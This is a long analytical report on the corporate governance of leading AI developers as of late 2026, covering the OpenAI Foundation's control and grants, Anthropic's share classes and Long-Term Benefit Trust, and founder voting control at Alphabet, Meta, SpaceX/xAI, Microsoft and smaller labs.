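The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, to more than 200 organisations. That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. The comparison is harsh because the Foundation received its new stake only in late October, and $140 billion of shares in an unlisted company is hard to sell. Grants have since increased. ITHome's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, reports $1 billion in new commitments over eight months, with hundreds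 of millions already paid.

Even $1 billion is only about 0.6% of the Foundation's holdings. US tax law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets a year. At that rate, the OpenAI Foundation would pay out more than $8 billion a year. The rule doesn't apply to it, but Not For Private Gain uses the rule as a benchmark and argues that an organisation whose leaders expect AGI soon has reason to spend quickly. Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no date for spending it. The Foundation also had no executive director in mid-2026, according to Inside Philanthropy.

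The Foundation can sell shares to pay for grants without weakening its control, which depends on the Class N stock. Keeping the shares, however, ties almost all of its wealth to the company it oversees. If its safety committee blocked a profitable model, the Foundation would have less to spend on curing diseases. Taylor presents this connection as a strength because the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the Foundation can give. But in a safety decision, it gives even a director who cares only about the Foundation's charitable work a reason to favour release.

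Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, described the Foundation at the trial in May 2026 as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The company employs the safety researchers, but the attorneys general agreed to the restructuring on the understanding that the Foundation would supervise those researchers.

### Musk's lawsuit and the postponed listing

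Taylor and Kolter were testifying in a case that might have undone OpenAI's structure. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had turned a charity he had helped fund into a business without his knowledge. He asked the court to reverse the reorganisation and remove both men from their posts, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion in gains. OpenAI had earlier published emails that it said showed Musk seeking a for-profit company under his own control in 2017.

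On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, rejected Musk's claims after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. The nine jurors decided that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Because the case was decided on the deadline, the verdict is not evidence that OpenAI kept its promises to donors.

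Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that three weeks later, on 8 June, OpenAI announced it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) but had not decided on timing. By September, Altman was calling this an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

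At the start of December, OpenAI was still a private company and expected to go public in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it was then trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

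Listing OpenAI's shares on a stock exchange would not by itself end the Foundation's control. If the Class N stock stays as it is, public shareholders will have no part in appointing the directors. But new investors might press the Foundation to give up some of its rights, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Foundation and the safety committee will keep theirs.

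### What "open" and "nonprofit" led people to expect

In 2015 OpenAI promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world, so it was reasonable to take "open" to mean open research. But in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI released during its dispute with Musk, Sutskever wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". More than two years later, OpenAI told the public in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

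OpenAI's first employees gave up money to join, as it did not match salaries at Google or Facebook and offered no stock options. It spent $7 million on its first 52 employees in 2016. One recruit said he was willing to leave Google partly because of OpenAI's mission. Staff who joined after 2019 could also expect a share in the profits, so the 700 employees who threatened to leave in 2023 had not all joined the same kind of organisation.

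OpenAI's nonprofit status meant that donors would receive no financial return. Musk says it also meant that OpenAI would never become a money-making business. Charity law generally requires an organisation to keep to its purpose and to any conditions attached to a gift, but it does not guarantee that the organisation's structure will never change. The jury left some questions undecided, including whether Musk's gifts came with such a condition.

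Civic groups have mostly focused on the money. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, told KQED that he did not oppose every nonprofit conversion and only wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to benefit humanity. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, another member of the petitioning coalition, wanted OpenAI's nonprofit funds to "serve the public good". EyesOnOpenAI goes further and wants an independent charity to control the assets. The OpenAI Foundation's growing grants may satisfy Blackwell and Aguilar, but EyesOnOpenAI is unlikely to be satisfied while nine directors serve on the boards of both the foundation and the company.

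These views come from organised groups and a litigant, so they are weak evidence of what the wider public thought. A 2018 survey measured how much Americans trusted OpenAI as a nonprofit, but not what they thought being a nonprofit committed it to.

Official descriptions have changed as well. In the October 2025 memorandum, OpenAI and the attorney general agreed that it had started "as a research lab". Just over a year later, the state's complaint called OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business". Taylor, announcing the new structure, wrote that "OpenAI remains a nonprofit". That is true of the Foundation, but people who pay for ChatGPT are customers of OpenAI Group PBC, which can distribute profits to Microsoft, employees and other investors.

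## Who controls Anthropic?

Two small groups control Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its directors. Seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single share. Investors who bought stock when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 own part of the company but cannot outvote either group.

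Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, while it was still a private company, and created the founders' share just before the listing.

### Five classes of stock

According to the cover of its October 2026 registration statement, Anthropic has five classes of stock, which differ in their voting and economic rights. Only two give their holders a financial interest in the company.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial interest |
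|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other stockholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

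Anthropic offered only Class A shares to the public. Anthropic and some existing stockholders sold about $93.5 billion worth of shares in the offering, roughly 6% of the company's value, so the public would have only a small minority of the votes even if all shares had equal voting power.

Class N stock carries the same financial rights as Class A but no general vote. If a business partner sells its Class N stock to an unrelated buyer, the stock generally becomes Class A and gains a vote. The partners can also influence the company in other ways. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon, another investor and supplier, has agreed to limit its stake to 12%. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its money and job offers helped bring Sam Altman back.

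The Trust owns the only Class T share, and the co-founders' company, Founder LLC, owns the only Class F share. Employees hold Class E shares, which Rijo says they lose if they go to work for a rival. This keeps the votes with current staff and away from people who might want Anthropic to fail.

Lichtenberg compares the design with those of Meta, Elon Musk's companies and the New York Times. The newspaper is the closest match for the Trust, because a family trust holds most of a special class of stock that elects a majority of the newspaper's directors. But the family also has money in the newspaper, whereas Anthropic's trustees own no part of Anthropic.

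### The seven founders

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, as Dina (2026) notes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, though Anthropic told Dina it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Being a cofounder therefore does not guarantee a say over the Class F share.

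The founders had no extra votes until 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic was preparing a special class of stock to help protect its leaders from outside shareholders. The next month the company asked its stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir's founders also have a class of stock whose number of votes rises and falls with everyone else's votes.

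A majority of the founders who remain in the group decides how to vote the Class F share, so with seven members, four must agree. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), if no majority agrees, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as Class A holders' votes. Ordinary stockholders would then decide the matter, because a 60–40 split among Class A holders would become a 60–40 split of the whole vote.

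Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities cannot revoke. These votes make no difference while the founders agree, because the founders already have a majority. If the founders deadlocked, the charities' shares would help decide the outcome of the Class F vote.

### How an election works

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Trust fills four of them, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article. Founders and public stockholders have no vote on those four seats.

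Holders of Class A and Class F stock vote together on the other three directors. Suppose investors who want higher profits nominate three candidates, and every holder of Class A stock supports them, casting 10 billion votes. The Class F share then carries 10.04 billion votes, 50.1% of the total, and the founders' three candidates win. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain just over a billion votes and the founders would still win. Any Class A stock the founders own adds to their lead.

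Public stockholders therefore cannot decide any of the seven seats as long as the founders agree. Reuters noted in September that these stockholders might have little practical influence, in a story that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

The founders cannot control the board alone either, because their votes fill only three seats. If the Trust's four directors agree, they can outvote the other three on any question decided by a simple majority, including who should be chief executive. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) focuses on who "actually gets to say no" when profit and mission conflict. On paper, the Trust's four directors have that power.

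They can do so only if all four seats are filled. Jay Kreps, a technology executive, left the board in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter as it stood before the listing. The Trust then had three directors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Investors had elected the other three, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

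Under that charter, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei would therefore have decided a three–three split over a model release. He would presumably have had a conflict on a motion to dismiss him, but a tied motion fails anyway. A single empty seat therefore reduced the Trust's majority to, at best, the power to block motions.

### The trustees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Stubbs followed in October.

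According to Popular AI's account of the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, which is consistent with that account if the Trust acts through the directors it elects. The Trust can also remove those directors, so a director who repeatedly ignores the trustees' concerns may lose the seat. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can halt a model's release itself.

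Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a legal account of the trust's original design, explains that the charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could materially affect the business or its organisation. loops gives two examples from the charter of September 2026, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the company's shares. Notice lets the trustees question or replace their directors before the company acts, but they depend on management to recognise when an action requires it.

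Mowshowitz thinks the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The recent appointments support him. Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all held senior positions in large organisations, but none of the four is known primarily for work in AI safety. Such experience may be what a board needs to stand up to a confident chief executive. It is less useful for judging whether the company's own researchers have tested a model properly, and for that the directors will need advice from people who do not report to management.

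The Trust chose Narasimhan and Liddell as directors. Both sit on the board's safety and risk committee, so they examine those subjects more closely than other directors do.

### Could stockholders overrule the Trust?

In 2024 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Anthropic's account suggested that stockholders could overrule, change or abolish the Trust, but the company had not published the terms on which they could do so. If a modest majority of investors could do this, the Trust would keep its power to elect directors only as long as investors were happy with its choices.

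The post also highlighted a provision that lets stockholders enforce the trust agreement if they have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Enforcing the agreement makes the trustees follow its terms, which is different from overruling the Trust and could even help the public if the trustees neglected their duties.

The Trust could probably block an ordinary charter amendment that would weaken its powers. Under Delaware law, the board must first propose the amendment, and the Trust's directors hold a majority of the board. Stockholders then vote, and a class of stock generally gets a separate vote on a change that would harm its special rights. The Trust is the only holder of Class T, so it could vote against the change and defeat it. loops found a similar protection in the September charter, which required the Trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several other classes,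 to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. The charter contained no clause that let other stockholders override the Trust, so loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

An older version of the charter contained a way around the Trust. According to an automated check of its text on Longterm Wiki, one option from November 2025 was for holders of 85% of the voting power to approve a change. If that threshold applied to today's general vote, the founders, who hold 50.1%, would also need about 70% of the Class A votes. Class A holders, who have the other 49.9%, could not reach 85% without the founders. This calculation only illustrates how the share classes interact, because Anthropic has since replaced that charter.

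Mowshowitz reads the October registration statement as letting a different coalition, the founders "with the employees", overrule the Trust. The wording on the cover allows this reading. It says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which implies exceptions, and it gives employees a vote on "certain limited matters" without listing them. Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. According to the cover, the Class F share's 50.1% applies to general matters and to directors other than the Trust's, so the founders could not overrule the Trust with that share alone. An override would need a separate vote, and Class E is the obvious way to include employees in it.

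The cover does not confirm Mowshowitz's reading, though, and it does not give the percentages on which the Trust's protection depends. If a bare majority of employees were enough, a popular chief executive could probably win the vote in a week. A requirement of 85% would let a fairly small group of worried employees block the change, and a waiting period would give the trustees time to explain themselves.

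Anthropic has at least answered the complaint about secrecy. It filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its registration statement, less than three weeks after loops had called for the trust agreement's release, so outsiders can now debate the actual terms. One gap may remain, because the September charter referred to a private Voting Agreement that the Trust had apparently joined, and loops thought it might bind the Trust's choice of directors. Agreements of this kind usually end when a company lists its shares, but a public statement that this one has ended would remove the doubt.

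If Mowshowitz is right, the listing has changed who can overrule the Trust. The concern in the 2024 post was investors who might want more profit. Public investors now have too few votes to overrule the Trust, and most business partners have none. The founders and employees know much more about the company's models, but they also own stock and work closely together. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they might also have a legal way to overrule the Trust.

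### Reasons for the design

Anthropic says it created the Trust because some of its decisions have consequences far beyond the company. When making them, directors elected by investors may give too much weight to profit, even though benefit corporation law lets them consider the public. Anthropic wanted its directors to have both the accountability and the right incentives to balance profit with the public interest. The trustees own no shares, so they have no financial stake in whether the company releases a profitable model or delays it.

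The case for the founders' share depends more on who the founders are. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the registration statement's description of the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They started the company to pursue that mission, whereas an outside investor might buy the stock only because it is rising. But the argument assumes that these seven people will keep their present views and judgement. The founders' share therefore relies partly on good intentions, even though the Trust exists because those might not be enough.

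Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Outsiders trying to take over the company would then need several annual elections to replace the directors. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement and now elect every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to stockholders. Anthropic's arrangement is intended to slow stockholders down. The Trust would still choose most of the directors, and with no founders' share to fill the remaining seats, it would become the strongest single power in the company.

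If the Trust lost its Class T stock to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This safeguard is weaker than the Trust because those provisions leave directors so much discretion.

Governance scholars disagree about how far to protect directors and trustees from stockholders. In a 2023 account for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, John Morley and colleagues present the Trust's independence as carefully limited. At first the Trust could elect only one of five directors, and its share grew to a majority as time passed or the company raised money. Fried and Reiter use the example of Ben & Jerry's to warn about directors who answer to nobody. Their warning is a reason for such limits, since Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors.

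From that point of view, an override is a sensible precaution in case the trustees start making bad decisions. But someone who fears that founders and employees will one day want to take a dangerous risk would see it as the Trust's main weakness. A high threshold partly addresses both concerns. Almost everyone would oppose trustees who behaved absurdly, so an override could still pass, but an honest dispute over safety would probably divide the staff and prevent one.

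In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, discussed the registration statement as an experiment in corporate governance. "Experiment" is a fair word because Anthropic's structure has not yet faced a public conflict comparable to OpenAI's 2023 crisis. The best evidence that the Trust works would be a case in which its directors stopped something the founders wanted and still had their seats a year later.

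### What changed with the listing

Investors bought more stock than Anthropic first planned to sell, and at a higher price, so the shares' very weak voting rights evidently did not deter many of them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The final offering was 980 million shares at $83, and the banks that managed the sale used their option to buy another 147 million.

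Outside investors also lost the only board seat reserved for them. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock, the kind that private investors usually buy, elected one director. Under the new structure, the Trust and the founders can between them elect all seven. Investors can, however, now sell their shares whenever the market is open.

Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which means that one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. Most listed companies must have a majority of independent directors and leave executive pay and board nominations to them. A controlled company may opt out of these rules, but its audit committee, which oversees the accounts, must still be independent.

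KSL attributes Anthropic's status to the independent Trust's power over the board. The company has used the exemption that comes with this status to put one of its own executives, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Her place on the committee should have little effect on the Trust's four board seats, since the trustees decide who fills them. It matters more for the other three, where the committee can recommend candidates and the founders' share can then elect them.

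The exemption is optional, so Anthropic could still follow the usual rules. Hastings provides some counterweight as lead independent director. The Trust's directors could presumably also press for a fully independent committee.

### What Anthropic tells investors and the public

On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic tells investors that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and refers them to a section on the risks this creates. Such warnings are normal, because a prospectus must tell buyers about anything that could cost them money. The Trust is one of these risks because its directors might put safety ahead of the share price.

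When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment that July, it described the Trust as a body that works to hold the company to its mission. The trustees can favour decisions that cost stockholders money, which makes the Trust partly a risk for investors and a reassurance for the public.

The difference in tone is greater on the dangers of AI. In the story that KSL carried, Reuters noted that Anthropic had warned its technology could cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. Mowshowitz found that the registration statement mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and treats alignment as a fairly ordinary problem. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right about that willingness, buyers of the stock may be surprised when the Trust's directors do what the structure allows.

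Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is written for a wider audience. Anthropic has promised to publish one every year, twice as often as the law requires. The report measures progress towards five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and ends with a commentary from the Trust. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". She gives examples of Claude's usefulness, including help for teams fighting Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the discovery of more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software.

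The commentary gives the trustees a regular chance to address the public, which most people who elect a company's directors never get. It would be most useful in a year when the trustees disagreed with management, but readers cannot yet know whether Anthropic would publish a harsh commentary.

Amodei also uses the word "lab" in her foreword, in its oldest sense of a place where people do experiments. She writes that "in the lab", Claude designed new proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing a drug.

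## Who controls the other leading developers?

Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, no frontier developer is known to have a separate body that chooses its directors on the public's behalf. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI all belong to larger companies in which one or two founders hold most of the votes. DeepMind spent years asking Google for more independence and did not get it. Most smaller developers are private companies that disclose little about who could overrule their founders.

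### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board as part of the deal, and Google agreed, but neither company published the members' names. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might build. On paper, this was a stronger power than that of Anthropic's trustees, who act only through the directors they elect. But the agreement has never been made public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone could enforce it.

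In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals. Google took over the health team two years later, and the panel ended.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had also sought a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. One option was a company limited by guarantee, a British form that has members instead of shareholders. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff in April 2021 that talks about the structure were over. Google planned to have a board made up mostly of its own senior executives review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

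DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned all its stock, and DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone. It reported a small profit for 2020, but its revenue came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. Google also had a reasonable case for keeping control, since it had paid for years of DeepMind's research. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of computing power, the same need that led OpenAI to take outside investors in 2019.

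In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. DeepMind was a British subsidiary and Brain was a team inside Google, so the combined organisation is part subsidiary and part division.

Google changed DeepMind's leadership again on 5 August 2026 (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the organisation and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. His job covers the Gemini app as well as Gemini model development and frontier research, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Hassabis gave up daily management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet.

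*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the restructuring to delayed models and a string of departures. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) reports two competing explanations of why Hassabis stepped back. Whichever is right, Google did not need the agreement of a trust, foundation or outside director to make the change. The chair of Google DeepMind also has less power than the chair of OpenAI or Alphabet, because the chair of a wholly owned business has only the powers its parent allows.

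### The founders' votes at Alphabet

Alphabet owns all of Google, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin can control Alphabet if they vote together. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, a total of 52.7%. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one and Class C shares carry none. If the two founders voted on opposite sides, the other stockholders would decide the outcome.

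Stockholders elect all ten of Alphabet's directors every year and can remove them with or without cause. Page and Brin could therefore replace the board, which could replace Pichai, who could replace Kavukcuoglu. The founders have not needed to replace the board, and both sit on it.

No Alphabet body has a legal duty to put the public first. In October 2025 the board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. John Hennessy, who chairs the board, linked the change to new issues that AI raises. The committee's members are all independent of management, but they assist a board that Alphabet describes as representing the interests of "shareholders as a whole". OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, belongs to a charity and can halt a release.

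According to Boardroom Alpha, stockholders voted in June 2026 on proposals that included one vote per share and board oversight of AI. The board opposed all ten stockholder proposals, and all of them failed. If both founders voted against a proposal, it could win at most 47.3% of the total vote.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta Superintelligence Labs has the most laboratory-like name of the large developers and the simplest chain of command. It is a division of Meta, with no separate stock or board. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, created it in 2025. He announced its first model in April 2026 in a statement on Meta's quarterly results (Meta, 2026).

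Zuckerberg had 60.8% of Meta's votes on 1 April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He holds almost all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The shares he votes, including a small number that belong to a research charity, make up about 13.5% of Meta's stock, so he would not have a majority if each share had one vote.

Eleven of the twelve directors nominated to Meta's board in 2026 counted as independent. The board can dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace the directors. They can therefore advise him, delay him or resign in public, but they cannot overrule him for long.

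In 2026, outside investors asked Meta to change its two-class stock structure and to publish voting results for each class separately. Because Zuckerberg's votes outweigh everyone else's, the published totals make it hard to see what other investors think. The board opposed both requests, and stockholders rejected the outside proposals at the annual meeting, Barchart reports.

Meta's directors defend the arrangement by saying it lets the company focus on the long term. There is some truth in this, because Zuckerberg can pay for AI research that other investors might want to cut. But his votes would also let him release a model even if other investors objected that it was unsafe. Meta's mission, "to build the future of human connection", gives nobody a legal right to stop him.

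### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. Nevada requires such a company to aim for a positive effect on society and the environment as well as profit. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at that time for allegedly abandoning its founding purpose. One of his lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing a year after the change.

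OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general for months before it could restructure. xAI had no charitable assets for a state to protect, so it could drop its public purpose without attracting much attention. If one person controls a company, its benefit corporation status may last only as long as that person wants it.

xAI then became part of a much larger business. It bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX paid in stock, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026). In its accounts, SpaceX treated both purchases as deals between companies under common control, since Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

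SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days earlier, put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4%. His Class B shares, voting as a separate class, also elect a majority of the directors. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, and the cover of its filing lists its industry code as 7370, for computer programming and data processing.

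Musk is harder to dismiss than Zuckerberg. At most companies, the directors can remove the chief executive. SpaceX can remove Musk as director, chairman or chief executive only if holders of a majority of the Class B votes approve, according to the passage quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026). A Reuters story, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, called this "effectively a self-vote". SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk without his consent even briefly, as OpenAI's directors did when they dismissed Sam Altman for five days.

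Before the listing, investment officials at some large investors complained in a letter that SpaceX's plan violated the principle of "one share, one vote" (Fortune, 2026). After the listing, SOC Investment Group told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had not disclosed the exodus of xAI's co-founders following the merger (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). This complaint points to a disadvantage of studying a developer through its parent's accounts. The departure of most of a research team's founders would be major news in an AI company's own prospectus, but it is easier to leave out of one that also covers rockets and satellites.

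A merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, might have changed the balance of votes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimated that Musk would have held about 74% of the votes in the combined company if his special shares had carried over. Betz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement*, reported that the talks ended in December because committees of directors at the two companies could not agree on valuation and other terms. This is slight evidence that directors can matter even in companies Musk leads, at least when two sets of stockholders have opposing interests in the price.

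Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) called xAI "Musk's frontier lab" when SpaceX's filing became public in May. In about three years, xAI had been a benefit corporation, an ordinary company, the owner of a social network and a subsidiary of SpaceX, and its name fitted all of these equally well.

### Microsoft's AI division

Microsoft is the only large parent company without a controlling founder. It has one class of common stock, with one vote per share, and no investor holds close to a majority. Its directors can dismiss the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the stockholders can replace the directors. In practice, stockholders could force a change only if large fund managers agreed on it.

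Microsoft created a division called Microsoft AI in March 2024 and hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run it. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited its freedom to pursue artificial general intelligence alone until October 2025, when the agreement that accompanied OpenAI's restructuring removed that limit. Microsoft soon announced a "superintelligence" team. It therefore competes with OpenAI while owning a large part of it.

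Microsoft also has a traditional industrial research laboratory, Microsoft Research, founded in 1991. The newer division builds commercial models and has a plainer name. Neither has any legal duty to the public beyond those of the rest of Microsoft.

### The smaller private developers

Safe Superintelligence has published very little about its ownership. Ilya Sutskever has been its chief executive since July 2025, when his co-founder Daniel Gross left. At its launch the company called itself a "straight-shot SSI lab" and promised that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. No trust or special charter is known to back that promise. If Sutskever and the company's investors disagreed about when to release something, outsiders would not know who could make the final decision.

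Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded in early 2025. According to press reports that year, she has one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined. The directors have a duty to balance profit and public benefit, but if that arrangement still stands, the others cannot outvote Murati on how to do so, and they cannot dismiss her.

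Mistral AI is a French simplified joint-stock company, a form that lets owners write most of their own rules, including how to remove the president. Arthur Mensch, one of its three founders, is the chief executive. In September 2025, ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-manufacturing machines, bought about 11% of Mistral and gained a seat on a committee that advises on strategy. That stake is far too small to give ASML control of the company.

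DeepSeek belongs mainly to Liang Wenfeng, who also co-founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Reports based on company records in early 2025 put his share at about 84%. DeepSeek releases many of its models for anyone to download, and its legal name includes the words "Basic Technology Research", but neither fact limits Liang's control over the company, including whether it releases its next model.

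French and Chinese law both require companies in general to take social interests into account, so these duties do not mark Mistral or DeepSeek as organisations with a public mission.

### The Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, is what many people might expect an AI lab to be. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in Seattle in 2014.

Ai2 trains language models called OLMo and publishes them with their training data and code, so that other researchers can study how the models were made. The leading companies no longer disclose this much about their best systems. Ai2 has less to lose than they do from publishing everything, because it does not depend on selling access to a model that competitors might copy.

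Ai2 depends on donors and grants. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia together committed $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. This is a large sum for a research institute, but Anthropic spent more than 120 times as much on computing in the first nine months of 2026. Ai2's smaller budget largely explains why it is not a frontier developer.

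### Names and control compared

In the table, "head" means the chief executive or, for a division, the person who runs it. The last column gives the position in early December 2026.

| Name | Legal form | Who can remove the head | Special public-purpose duty | Listed or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | The company's board, which the nonprofit appoints | Yes | Private |
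| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The board, most of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects | Yes | Listed |
| Google DeepMind | Part subsidiary, part division of Google | Google's chief executive | No | Parent listed |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division of an ordinary corporation | Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg | No | Parent listed |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Musk, through his Class B votes | No; dropped by May 2024 | Parent listed |
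| Microsoft AI | Division of an ordinary corporation | Microsoft's chief executive | No | Parent listed |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private company | Not public | None known | Private |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Public benefit corporation | Reportedly nobody without Murati's agreement | Yes | Private |
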